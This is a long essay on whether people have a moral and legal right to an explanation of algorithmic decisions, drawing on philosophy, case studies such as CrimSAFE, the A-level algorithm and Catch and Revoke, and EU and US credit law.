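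If explanations are not the best means, Vredenburgh's argument fails by her own definition of "necessary". *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) gave some early reasons to think they are not. A right to an explanation relies on individuals to challenge bad decisions, and few people have ever used their existing right to ask organisations for the data held on them. Those who get an explanation may still be unable to tell from it that a system is biased, and it will often come too late to help them.

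Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who was able to challenge his job rejections without an explanation from the employers. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for several low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All of them used personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on this evidence alone. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score may not realise that the employer was using it as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. They need the employer's reasons to see what is wrong.

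But most applicants in this story lack a lawyer. A regulator who audited the personality tests would help every applicant, including those who never ask for an explanation. Vredenburgh herself wants free advocates and approves of using statistical patterns to detect discrimination. Karlan and Kugelberg seem to have the better argument where a system treats a whole group badly.

Rubel, Castro and Pham's *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* describes a case in which someone needed an explanation to contest a mistake. In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or look after himself, and his mother Carmen wanted him to move in with her. The manager of her apartment complex had him screened by a program, CrimSAFE, and turned him away when it reported a disqualifying criminal record. The report gave no date, offence or outcome. No court had convicted Mikhail of a crime, but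 Carmen could not contest the accusation without knowing what it was. Rubel and colleagues argue that withholding these details was a wrong in itself, on top of the harm of the refusal, because people need such information to run their lives by their own values.

An audit of CrimSAFE's average accuracy would not have shown Carmen Arroyo what to rebut. But she only needed to know what record the program had found, not how it worked. A right to see her own file would have covered that, so a critic could say that a separate right to an explanation adds nothing here. Seeing the file may not be enough, though. Rubel and colleagues also describe a woman in Arkansas who discovered that background checks attributed another woman's drug charge to her. One of the background-check companies had a policy of never correcting its records. Vredenburgh thinks an explanation can't help someone overturn a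 decision unless there is an appeals process, and that such a process is useless to people who can't tell whether to appeal.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Yet many rights protect people against things that rarely happen, and here nobody knows in advance who will need the protection. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year, and 20 of the refusals contain mistakes that only an explanation would reveal. The lender would have to explain all 10,000 refusals. At 5 euros each, this would cost 50,000 euros a year, or 2,500 for each mistake that someone could discover. That may be reasonable for mortgages but excessive for mobile phone contracts. Rarity therefore matters because it raises the cost of each correction, but how much it matters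 depends on how a mistake affects the person.

### The price of explaining

Vredenburgh considers cost the most serious objection to her argument. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while an accurate one may be so complex that only experts can use it. Decision-makers could tailor an explanation to each person, but this would be very expensive. She proposes that decision-makers describe the rules in general terms and that experts help people with the rest free of charge.

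She uses an algorithm that the Australian government ran to detect overpaid welfare benefits to show how much people can achieve by knowing a general rule. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and claimed benefits in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and might receive a demand for money she did not owe. Once campaigners had made the method public, people could see the error and correct it without knowing the details of their own case. The example favours her argument, however, because the whole mistake lay in one simple rule that somebody had written. If a neural network wrongly flagged the same worker, there might be no such rule to publish.

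Taylor adds that a right to explanation would require far more openness from banks, hospitals and police forces than anyone ever demanded of actuaries or bank managers. Whether it is fair to ask more of machines than of people is a separate dispute. Vredenburgh replies that institutions already have similar duties. British guidance on workplace discipline, for example, asks employers to have clear rules and to record the reasons for any action they take.

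Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that an explanation for self-advocacy has to be reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning someone else can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy wherever decision-makers have to discover their criteria and cannot set them in advance, and clearer writing and free experts would not remove this conflict.

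A laboratory hiring its first researcher in a new field can fix a checklist beforehand or work out what matters as it reads the applications. If it uses a checklist, rejected candidates can check its reasons against the list, but it may lose the best candidate over an item that turns out not to matter. If it decides as it reads, it may choose better, but nobody can easily check the reasons it gives afterwards, and the hiring committee may itself be wrong about them. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems. They conclude that a general duty to give full explanations would make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot justify such a duty by itself. Where people are entitled to full explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust.

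This limits the right, but not in the cases where Vredenburgh thinks it is strictest. A criminal court should know what counts as a crime before the trial begins, and a welfare office should know who is eligible before anyone applies. For jobs, she already accepts abstract explanations, provided that candidates have an equal chance to learn what employers want. The alternative grounds are also close to hers. She thinks self-advocacy matters because institutions are neither fair nor legitimate without it.

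Lending falls in between. The bank knows in advance that it wants borrowers who repay, but relies on training to find which facts predict repayment. If an explainable model were less accurate, the bank would wrongly refuse some people it would have accepted using the network. On Vredenburgh's test of tolerable cost, their complaint would count as much as that of an applicant who wants an explanation.

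### Due consideration

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe people consideration when making decisions about them, both in what they believe about them and in how they act, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. A loan officer who throws away half of an application unread wrongs the applicant even if the refusal is correct, and a well-written letter of explanation would not put that right. A bank that relies on a network it does not understand may wrong applicants in a similar way, because it cannot tell whether the network's output properly reflects what they submitted.

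A duty of this kind avoids some of the problems with a right to an explanation because it does not depend on applicants reading, understanding or using anything. Washington could have violated it with IMPACT before any teacher complained. But it may give applicants less. A bank could study its model thoroughly, satisfy itself that each application is properly considered, and still tell a refused applicant nothing about what to change or how to appeal.

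Grant and colleagues treat violations of the duty as a strong reason against opaque systems, though other reasons could outweigh it. A bank whose network makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers will say that using the network is the more considerate choice. An applicant whom the network wrongly refused could fairly answer that, although the bank was careful about applicants in general, it never considered her case.

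## Explanation as a condition of legitimate public power

A government acts in its citizens' name and with their money, so it may owe the public an explanation even if nobody it decides about asks for one. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that it does. Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on individuals' interest in informed self-advocacy, whereas Lazar holds that the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community that allows them to exercise power.

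### From power to publicity

Lazar defines having power over others as being able to shape their prospects, options or attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Computer systems can concentrate this power. In the past, people could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company behind COMPAS can do it by telling engineers to use one definition of fairness instead of another.

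Lazar thinks good results are not enough to justify such power, because it threatens people's freedom and equality. The powerful must also stay within set limits, apply rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, and answer to someone who can challenge and replace them. And they need the right to exercise power, which he thinks comes from the people's authorisation. Only an overwhelmingly important goal can excuse them from these conditions.

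Lazar next argues for a publicity requirement, under which the people who authorise power must be able to find out whether officials meet the conditions attached to it. Otherwise they can't hold officials to any limits. Authorisation, like consent, also has to be informed. Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer choose 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter, the passer-by can't tell whether the order comes from a constable or an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

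Lazar also claims that people who cannot tell whether the powerful are treating them as equals are not being treated as equals. That seems too strong, since a secret lottery for school places could be fair. His argument still holds, though, because parents would have no assurance that the lottery was fair and no way to object if someone had rigged it.

The last step in the argument is that officials who use an opaque system may be unable to show that they meet the conditions. One of Lazar's examples is the Australian algorithm that averaged welfare claimants' incomes. He reports that a class action exposed the rule it applied, which the government had no right to apply.

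This step is more convincing for systems that are secret than for systems that are complex. Much of what Lazar wants the public to know concerns the procedure around a model, such as who authorised it, what data it uses and who is responsible for it. A government can disclose all this about a neural network that nobody understands. But Lazar also wants evidence that the model responds to features that matter for the decision, which requires some understanding of the model itself. He holds that officials must be able to explain their decisions, or the system as a whole, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, though they need not explain every decision.

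A related idea in political philosophy is public reason, which holds that a government must be able to defend its rules on grounds that citizens can share despite their different religions and moral views. It can defend a check on benefit claims by pointing to the cost of fraud, but not by citing scripture, which is a reason only for believers. John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas developed versions of this idea, and Reuben Binns has applied it to algorithms. Lazar thinks it may be right, but that it matters more that the government's reasons are on record so that people can object to them. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, worries that such theories rest on what idealised citizens would accept and leave real citizens little to do. She would let officials give controversial and even partisan reasons, provided they have to defend them in public.

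### Who gains power from an explanation

Pamuk argues that the two most prominent remedies for opacity shift power in the wrong direction. One is the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues recommend partly because people can act on it. Pamuk agrees that they can, but illustrates the drawback with an imagined child-protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents how to get their child back. They might have to keep appointments, give up alcohol or move house. With so much at stake, they have little choice but to try, yet they cannot ask why moving would make the child safer or whether the agency should be taking their housing into account at all. The explanation gives them a way to recover their child, but it also increases the agency's control over their private lives and suggests that the fault lies with them rather than with the rule.

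A human caseworker could make the same demands. Pamuk replies that parents can argue with a caseworker, whose demands are also more likely to make sense to them. Even so, the problem is what the agency leaves out of its explanation, since parents who were told nothing would be just as much in its power and less likely to recover their child. Her argument therefore supports supplementing counterfactuals rather than withholding them.

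The other remedy is full technical disclosure, in which an agency might publish its model's structure, parameters and feature attributions. Pamuk thinks this is both too much information and too little, because most people cannot interpret it without help. Officials often can't either, so they rely on experts, who frequently work for the company that built the system. These experts decide what to pass on and how to simplify it, and the public cannot hold them to account. *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that buying AI from private vendors makes it even harder for the public to learn what its government is doing. Pamuk still prefers disclosure to complete secrecy.

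### Justifying the system

Pamuk lists five things that a government could justify:

1. the decision in an individual case
2. the rule that the model applies
3. the choice of what the model should optimise
4. how developers trained it to do this, and how well it does it
5. its effects on society, including who gains and who loses

Counterfactuals and technical disclosure concern the first two, which are hard to make sense of when a model is complex. Pamuk wants officials to focus on the other three, and calls the result a system-level justification. This justification must be intelligible to the public and normative, defending the system by appeal to values. Only the people responsible for the system can give it.

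Suppose a child-protection tool ranks 1,000 reports, of which 100 concern children in real danger. If the agency investigates the 200 highest-ranked reports, it finds 60 of these children and investigates 140 other families needlessly. If it investigates 400, it finds 80 and needlessly investigates 320 families. An official who chooses 400 has to explain why finding 20 more children is worth 180 more needless investigations. People can argue about this without knowing how the tool ranks the reports.

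This approach avoids the problem of unreadable models without solving it. Like an audit of average accuracy, it would not have helped Carmen Arroyo contest her son's supposed criminal record, so it can supplement individual explanations but not replace them.

### Catch and Revoke

In March 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the US State Department was launching "Catch and Revoke", an effort to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. The effort included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of students' social media accounts. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government first referred to a 1952 immigration law and later only to a criminal-records check. It did not show the students any evidence or explain how it was using AI.

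A counterfactual might have told a student that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted the words "Zionist settlers" from her posts. Other students would then have known what not to write, and Pamuk points out that this would have had an enormous chilling effect on speech. A list of heavily weighted phrases might have shown that the model was flagging verses from the Quran, but not whether there was any defensible reason for it. For a system-level justification, the government would have had to state:

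- how it defined support for terrorism and antisemitism, and what examples it used
- whether it looked for every kind of terrorism or only one
- whether the system affected people from some countries more than others
- how it weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a terrorist sympathiser

Judge Young's *Deportation Ruling* (2025), in a case brought by the American Association of University Professors, describes how Homeland Security analysts went through about 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names. Nobody had given the official in charge a definition of "supporting terrorist organizations".

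*Memorandum of Decision* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) relies on the same undisputed findings. It adds that a senior consular official who wrote recommendations to the Secretary of State had received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism and believed there was "a common understanding in our culture". The court held that the immigration provisions the government had used were unconstitutional when applied to protected speech.

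Pamuk's questions were therefore the right ones, and the government would have struggled to answer the first. But the court findings suggest that much of the opacity came from secrecy and undefined terms rather than from a model too complex to understand. It is still unclear how much AI contributed. The United Automobile Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed with two other unions, alleges that the government used AI to review students' accounts, but cites Axios for the number of accounts. According to Courthouse News Service's *International students continue to challenge Trump admin* (2026), immigration officers also ran students' names through a criminal-records database. A student told only that she had failed a records check could hardly tell whether her posts had played a part.

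### The A-level algorithm

In 2020 the pandemic forced the British government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide many university places. The exams regulator used an algorithm to assign grades based on each school's past results and how its students ranked against one another. Roughly, if a school's twenty history students usually earned two top grades, only the two highest-ranked students would get one, however good the third was. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst.

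A student given a counterfactual explanation would have learned that they needed a higher rank, which they could no longer achieve, and the school's past results would have gone unquestioned. The variables and weights would have shown that school size mattered, but not whether it should. In Pamuk's account, the government did give system-level justifications. It explained how its aims of limiting grade inflation and keeping results close to past averages had led it to penalise some types of school. People could then trace the unfairness to particular choices. Protests followed, and the head of the regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned.

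To justify the algorithm, the government would also have had to explain why keeping national results stable was a good enough reason to lower the grade of a strong student at a school with weak past results, and it would have been better to do so before issuing the grades. It is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed to the protests, since students could see that their grades were lower than expected. The algorithm was also not a learned model, as Pamuk acknowledges, so the case provides little evidence about systems that nobody can interpret.

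Pamuk also uses the case against Lazar. The algorithm had proper authorisation, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, so it passed Lazar's procedural tests, yet the public judged it unfair. Lazar could reply that these tests are not meant to be sufficient, because power must also serve justified ends. But he says much less about how the public should judge those ends, which is the question Pamuk's proposal addresses.

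### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a machine-learning model to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The model gives each child a risk score based on public records, including records from courts, jails, and homelessness and behavioural health services. Call screeners combine the score with their own judgement to decide whether someone should investigate in person.

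The county has been unusually open. It published much of its data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher observe the screening centre. Pamuk reports that experts nevertheless disagree about the results. The tool's designers found that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, and found that screeners reduced these disparities by distrusting the scores. One critic argues that the tool discriminates against poor people.

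Pamuk thinks county officials should have defended their aims in a public forum that reached the families most affected. They would have had to acknowledge their trade-offs and explain how the tool had changed screening for different groups. They might also have had to say why a record of using public services should count against a parent, when a family that can pay for private help may leave no such record. A public hearing would not settle whether the scores are racially biased, which is partly a statistical question. But experts may also disagree about what counts as bias, and Pamuk does not think they should decide this for everyone else.

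### Whether anyone would read it

Few voters are likely to read a county's account of how it weighs missed abuse against needless investigations. Pamuk accepts that system-level justifications help only if the public is engaged and critical and there is some way to sanction officials. Lazar's requirement is less vulnerable to this objection, because he asks only that explanations be available to competent citizens who want them. If publishing an explanation would help people cheat the system or expose military plans, he would let officials give it to the public's representatives instead.

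A few readers may be enough if they can act on what they learn. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* reports that internal documents about Catch and Revoke, including dossiers on five students, first became public at the professors' trial in July 2025. In the California case, a student newspaper and one former student relied on a record of about 2,200 pages that hardly any voters will read.

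But this makes the public depend on lawyers and journalists instead of engineers, so Pamuk's complaint about intermediaries partly applies to her own proposal. This dependence is less serious, because people don't need technical training to see the problem when they hear that officials had no definition of antisemitism.

People with little political influence pose a harder problem. Foreign students cannot vote, and the families whom child-welfare agencies investigate are often poor. Pamuk wants the public to judge algorithmic systems by political standards, but a majority might read a candid justification and approve of it. The White House had openly promised to cancel the visas of "all Hamas sympathizers on college campuses", and courts applying constitutional rights ruled against the government. Pamuk allows for such lawsuits but treats them as separate from the political accountability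 she proposes, though they may be the more important protection for an unpopular minority.

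## What the law requires to be explained

Loan applicants can sue a lender over its legal duties but not over purely moral ones. In the European Union, the most important legal duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before any lender used neural networks to choose borrowers.

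### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

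Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask an organisation that processes their data whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing for them.

Neither article contains the word "explanation". Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, does list an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but create no duties by themselves. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how scholars came to disagree about whether the GDPR contains a full right to explanation or only a limited right to be informed.

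Sceptics such as Sandra Wachter could point out that legislators had kept the explanation out of the binding text. Article 13 also uses the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" for what organisations must tell people when they collect their data. At that point there is no decision to explain, so the phrase seems to refer to the system in general. Supporters of a right to explanation could answer that people can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

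The lender with the points table could satisfy the narrow reading by telling everyone in advance that it considers income, missed payments and years in the job. The wider reading would also require it to tell the refused applicant how these led to a score of 16.

### When a score counts as a decision

The first major ruling concerned who is responsible for a credit score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the complaint of a woman who had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. It refused to disclose which elements it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

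If only the lender's refusal was a decision, the loan applicant could not get an explanation of her score from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain anything under Article 15(1)(h), and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

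Article 22 therefore prohibits such scores unless one of the three exceptions applies. The ruling also makes it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal, because the test is how much the lender relies on the score. But a lender whose staff weigh the score against other evidence, and often depart from it, may still fall outside the article, and an applicant cannot easily tell whether the lender that refused her does this.

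### An explanation for a ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU settled the dispute about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency sued and lost, but after the final judgment in 2019 it still gave CK no further information. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough.

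What the agency had told her was that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal hard to understand. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
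- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see scores that the agency had calculated using the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check whether the agency's account was true.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) contains a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's own case. It reasoned mainly from the right's purpose, which is to help people use their Article 22 right to contest a decision. They cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

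The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had "actually applied", clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it had used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept information on how far changing her data would have altered the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

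A short points table may also be enough, since the Court objected to complex formulas, but publishing a network's ten million parameters clearly would not be. The Court also held that a company must explain a calculation even if it is complex. This is stricter than the EU expert group's guidelines and the OECD principles, which both make allowances where an explanation is not feasible. If Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a lender's decisions, the lender must investigate further or choose another model when it cannot tell how its network uses an applicant's data.

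Counterfactuals partly solve the problem, because they meet the requirement to explain the procedure actually applied, at least for the changes the lender has tested on the network. But an applicant given only a counterfactual about income would not learn that the network had also used her address. The ruling leaves national courts to decide how much more she needs to know.

The Court treated mistakes in the data separately. Another part of Article 15 lets people check the data an organisation holds on them, even if they have no right to an explanation. This supports the critics who argue that someone like Carmen Arroyo needed access to a file more than an explanation of the program. CK, however, could have confirmed that all her data was correct and still not known why it made her a bad risk.

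### Who may see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that invokes a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

So CK might never see part of the explanation, but an authority or court could check it. This matters in a case like hers, where the agency's account contradicted the result. The authority or court needs enough expertise to recognise a misleading account, and the Vienna court had to appoint an expert even to decide what to ask for.

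### Germany's SCHUFA rulings of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had to apply these rulings in a case brought by four people about their SCHUFA scores. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each of them a letter listing the stored data and the scores it had passed on over the previous twelve months. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, tables in the letters also showed the risk of default for each type of data used. The claimants still wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated these figures.

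SCHUFA won its appeals on 21 October 2026, and the cases went back to the appeal court in Dresden, which had largely sided with the claimants. But the written reasons are less favourable to the company. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that if a score really determined whether someone got a contract, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against one another, and cannot refuse merely by calling the method a trade secret.

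The judges also made it easier for applicants, who cannot see a bank's internal files, to prove that a score was decisive. They named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof. According to *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), if a refusal follows soon after SCHUFA sends a lender a score, courts should presume that the score caused the refusal.

However, the judges doubted whether people have any right to an explanation of the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Lenders do not see this score, so they cannot rely on it. Consumers may therefore get an explanation of a score that has already led a lender to refuse them a loan, but not of the score they look up to check their own creditworthiness.

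Hubrig objects that the court has turned a right to control one's data into a way of limiting damage afterwards. Someone who only wants to know how SCHUFA weighs the data must wait until they suffer a concrete disadvantage. This is a serious gap if explanations are meant to help people plan, as Vredenburgh and Vaassen argue. But the wording of the GDPR partly supports the court, because it guarantees information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions and does not clearly guarantee it for anything else. SCHUFA's new points table lets people plan, which the ruling does not require.

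### Loans, jobs and benefits

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives loan applicants a right to an explanation that doesn't depend on what counts as a decision. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment involves any automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant no longer has to show that the score was decisive, and can also give the lender their own point of view.

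But the duty falls on the lender, and in the SCHUFA case the CJEU observed that a lender generally lacks the information needed to explain a bureau's score. Lenders will have to obtain it from the bureau or give a vague explanation. The directive does not define "logic", and Górski lists readings that range from merely saying that the lender used AI to disclosing the complete formula.

The directive also restricts lenders to relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. This protects even applicants who never ask for an explanation. Germany has a similar rule in a new section of its data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026. The industry association Bitkom (2026) criticised an earlier draft for prohibiting the use of address data without exception, though the customer who asked SCHUFA what her flat had to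 do with her finances might prefer such a prohibition to a better explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends explanations to other fields, including hiring and public benefits. It applies to decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

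Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. A job applicant could demand an explanation even if a recruiter had read the program's ranking and then chosen someone else. But it applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, so Górski concludes that it adds nothing for credit decisions. It will also take time to affect decisions about jobs. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date for systems on this list is 2 December 2027.

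### Specific reasons in American credit law

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for these. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

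The official commentary on the regulation allows a lender that uses a scoring system to find the reasons for a refusal in two ways. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The two comparisons can produce different reasons. In the points-table example, the refused applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants on missed payments and years in the job, so the lender could list those two factors as reasons.

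Suppose instead that the lender compares her with people who only just pass. These people typically earn what she does, have no missed payments and have just started their jobs. Her three years in her job now count in her favour, so the missed payment is the only reason left.

A US lender also does not have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The commentary allows the lender to write "length of residence" when the problem is that she moved recently. A refused applicant therefore learns which facts mattered, but not that 8,000 more in income would have been enough. However, she does not have to prove that a computer made the decision alone. A European applicant may receive a fuller answer under the GDPR, but she may first have to argue that she is entitled to one.

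### Whether to ask for a justification instead

Górski argues that the law should require a justification of the decision rather than a technical explanation. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from the reasons they give to defend it. The parties to a case expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them to the result, not to report her brain activity or stray thoughts. A judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit bureau should not be able to either.

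Górski objects that researchers designed technical explanations for developers, who use them to find faults in models. In research he cites, lawyers had difficulty working with explanations that marked the passages of a text that most influenced a program's classification. A consumer who learns that a factor has a weight of 40% is unlikely to find that explanation easier to use. Górski therefore thinks lenders can formally comply with a right to explanation without giving consumers anything they can use.

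The CJEU had already addressed part of this complaint in 2025, when it ruled that a complex formula is not an explanation. But a concise account of how a system works can still omit the reasons for making it work that way. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her missed payment took 10 points off her score and that she was four points short. A justification would also include the lender's claim that people who have missed a payment default more often, its view that this is relevant to a loan of this size, and the steps she can take if the record is wrong. She could then challenge the lender's claim about defaults as well as its record of the payment.

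The lender could also write a justification that sounds good but is inadequate. "We refused you because you missed a payment" cites a sensible reason, but the same lender would accept someone with the same missed payment, the same three years in the job and an income of 48,000, so the missed payment cannot justify the refusal by itself. The applicant cannot see this without knowing how the lender combines the factors, which is the sort of technical information that Górski wants to make less prominent.

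The justification given for a neural network's decision may have nothing to do with its cause. A loan officer could read an application, notice a missed payment and use it to make a plausible case for refusal, although the network had refused the applicant because of her address. Judges can also rationalise decisions they reached on other grounds, but their stated reasons still constrain them, because a higher court can overturn a judgment that those reasons do not support. A bank's justification would need to constrain the bank in the same way. If the applicant proved that she had never missed a payment, the bank would have to reconsider the refusal on that basis, even if the network still rejected her.

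That would protect her against a bad reason the bank gave, but not against one it left out. The agency's account of CK's good credit standing, for example, did not fit its actual assessment. The CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" gives people a way to challenge such an account. Górski accepts that staff can use technical explanations to prepare the reasons they give consumers. The lender would then have to find out that the network had relied on the address before deciding whether it could defend the refusal.

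## Whether accuracy can take the place of explanation

A lender that can't explain why its network refused someone may argue instead that the network makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the points table gets 120 of every 1,000 applications wrong and the network only 90. If the lender went back to the table so that it could explain its decisions, it would wrongly refuse another 30 applicants in every 1,000 or give them loans they can't repay. Philosophers have mostly made this argument about medicine, where the extra mistakes could cause deaths.

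Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, calls such arguments outcome-based. Combined, they run roughly as follows:

1. The best procedure for a high-stakes decision is the one that gives the right result most often.
2. People can find out by testing that a system is reliable, without understanding how it works.
3. The most accurate systems are often opaque, so insisting on explanations costs accuracy.
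4. Whatever else people want from explanations, they can get in other ways.
5. A more accurate system leads to more correct decisions.
6. So people should use the most accurate system, even if nobody can explain its outputs.

Vredenburgh, Vaassen and Lazar would reject the first premise, because they think institutions owe people more than correct results. Buijsman agrees, but he also argues that the case fails even for someone who cares only about results.

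### Treatments nobody understands

The philosopher Alex John London, whom Buijsman quotes at length, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2019. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and are still unsure why it works. They were right to prescribe both drugs, because patients benefited.

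Plausible explanations, however, have harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because their theory of the disease implied that this would keep it from coming back. Clinical trials later showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and these people developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" and concludes that where doctors know little about causes, patients are safer with a well-tested tool that nobody understands than with a less accurate one that seems to make sense.

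London also has an answer to the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. The model was right about asthmatics' risk of dying given the care the hospital normally provides. It was wrong only as a guide to who could do without that care. London's remedy is to use a model only for the decision it has been tested on. But somebody has to notice that these are two different questions, and in this case the clue was the strange link the model made between asthma and low risk.

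He wants trials that compare a model with ordinary care and measure what happens to patients, followed by regular checks, so that doctors need not take its accuracy on trust. Hackstadt (2026), in *Beyond Explainability*, illustrates the need for this with a 2021 investigation of a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The investigation found that the program performed worse than the company claimed. The program also relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered, so its predictions often added nothing to what they knew.

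### What makes a system reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the second premise a philosophical basis in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* Their view, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Doctors could therefore be justified in believing that a program has calculated the right chemotherapy dose even if they cannot follow the calculation.

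A good test score is not enough to make a process reliable. Durán and Jongsma list four indicators:

- verification and validation, in which developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is a mere artefact of how they built the model
- a record of where the system has succeeded and failed
- the judgement of experts in the field

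The last of these can disqualify a system that does well on the others. Buijsman's example is a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it scored well on a test, it would not be reliable in this sense, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. A system also needs a track record in the place where it is used. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

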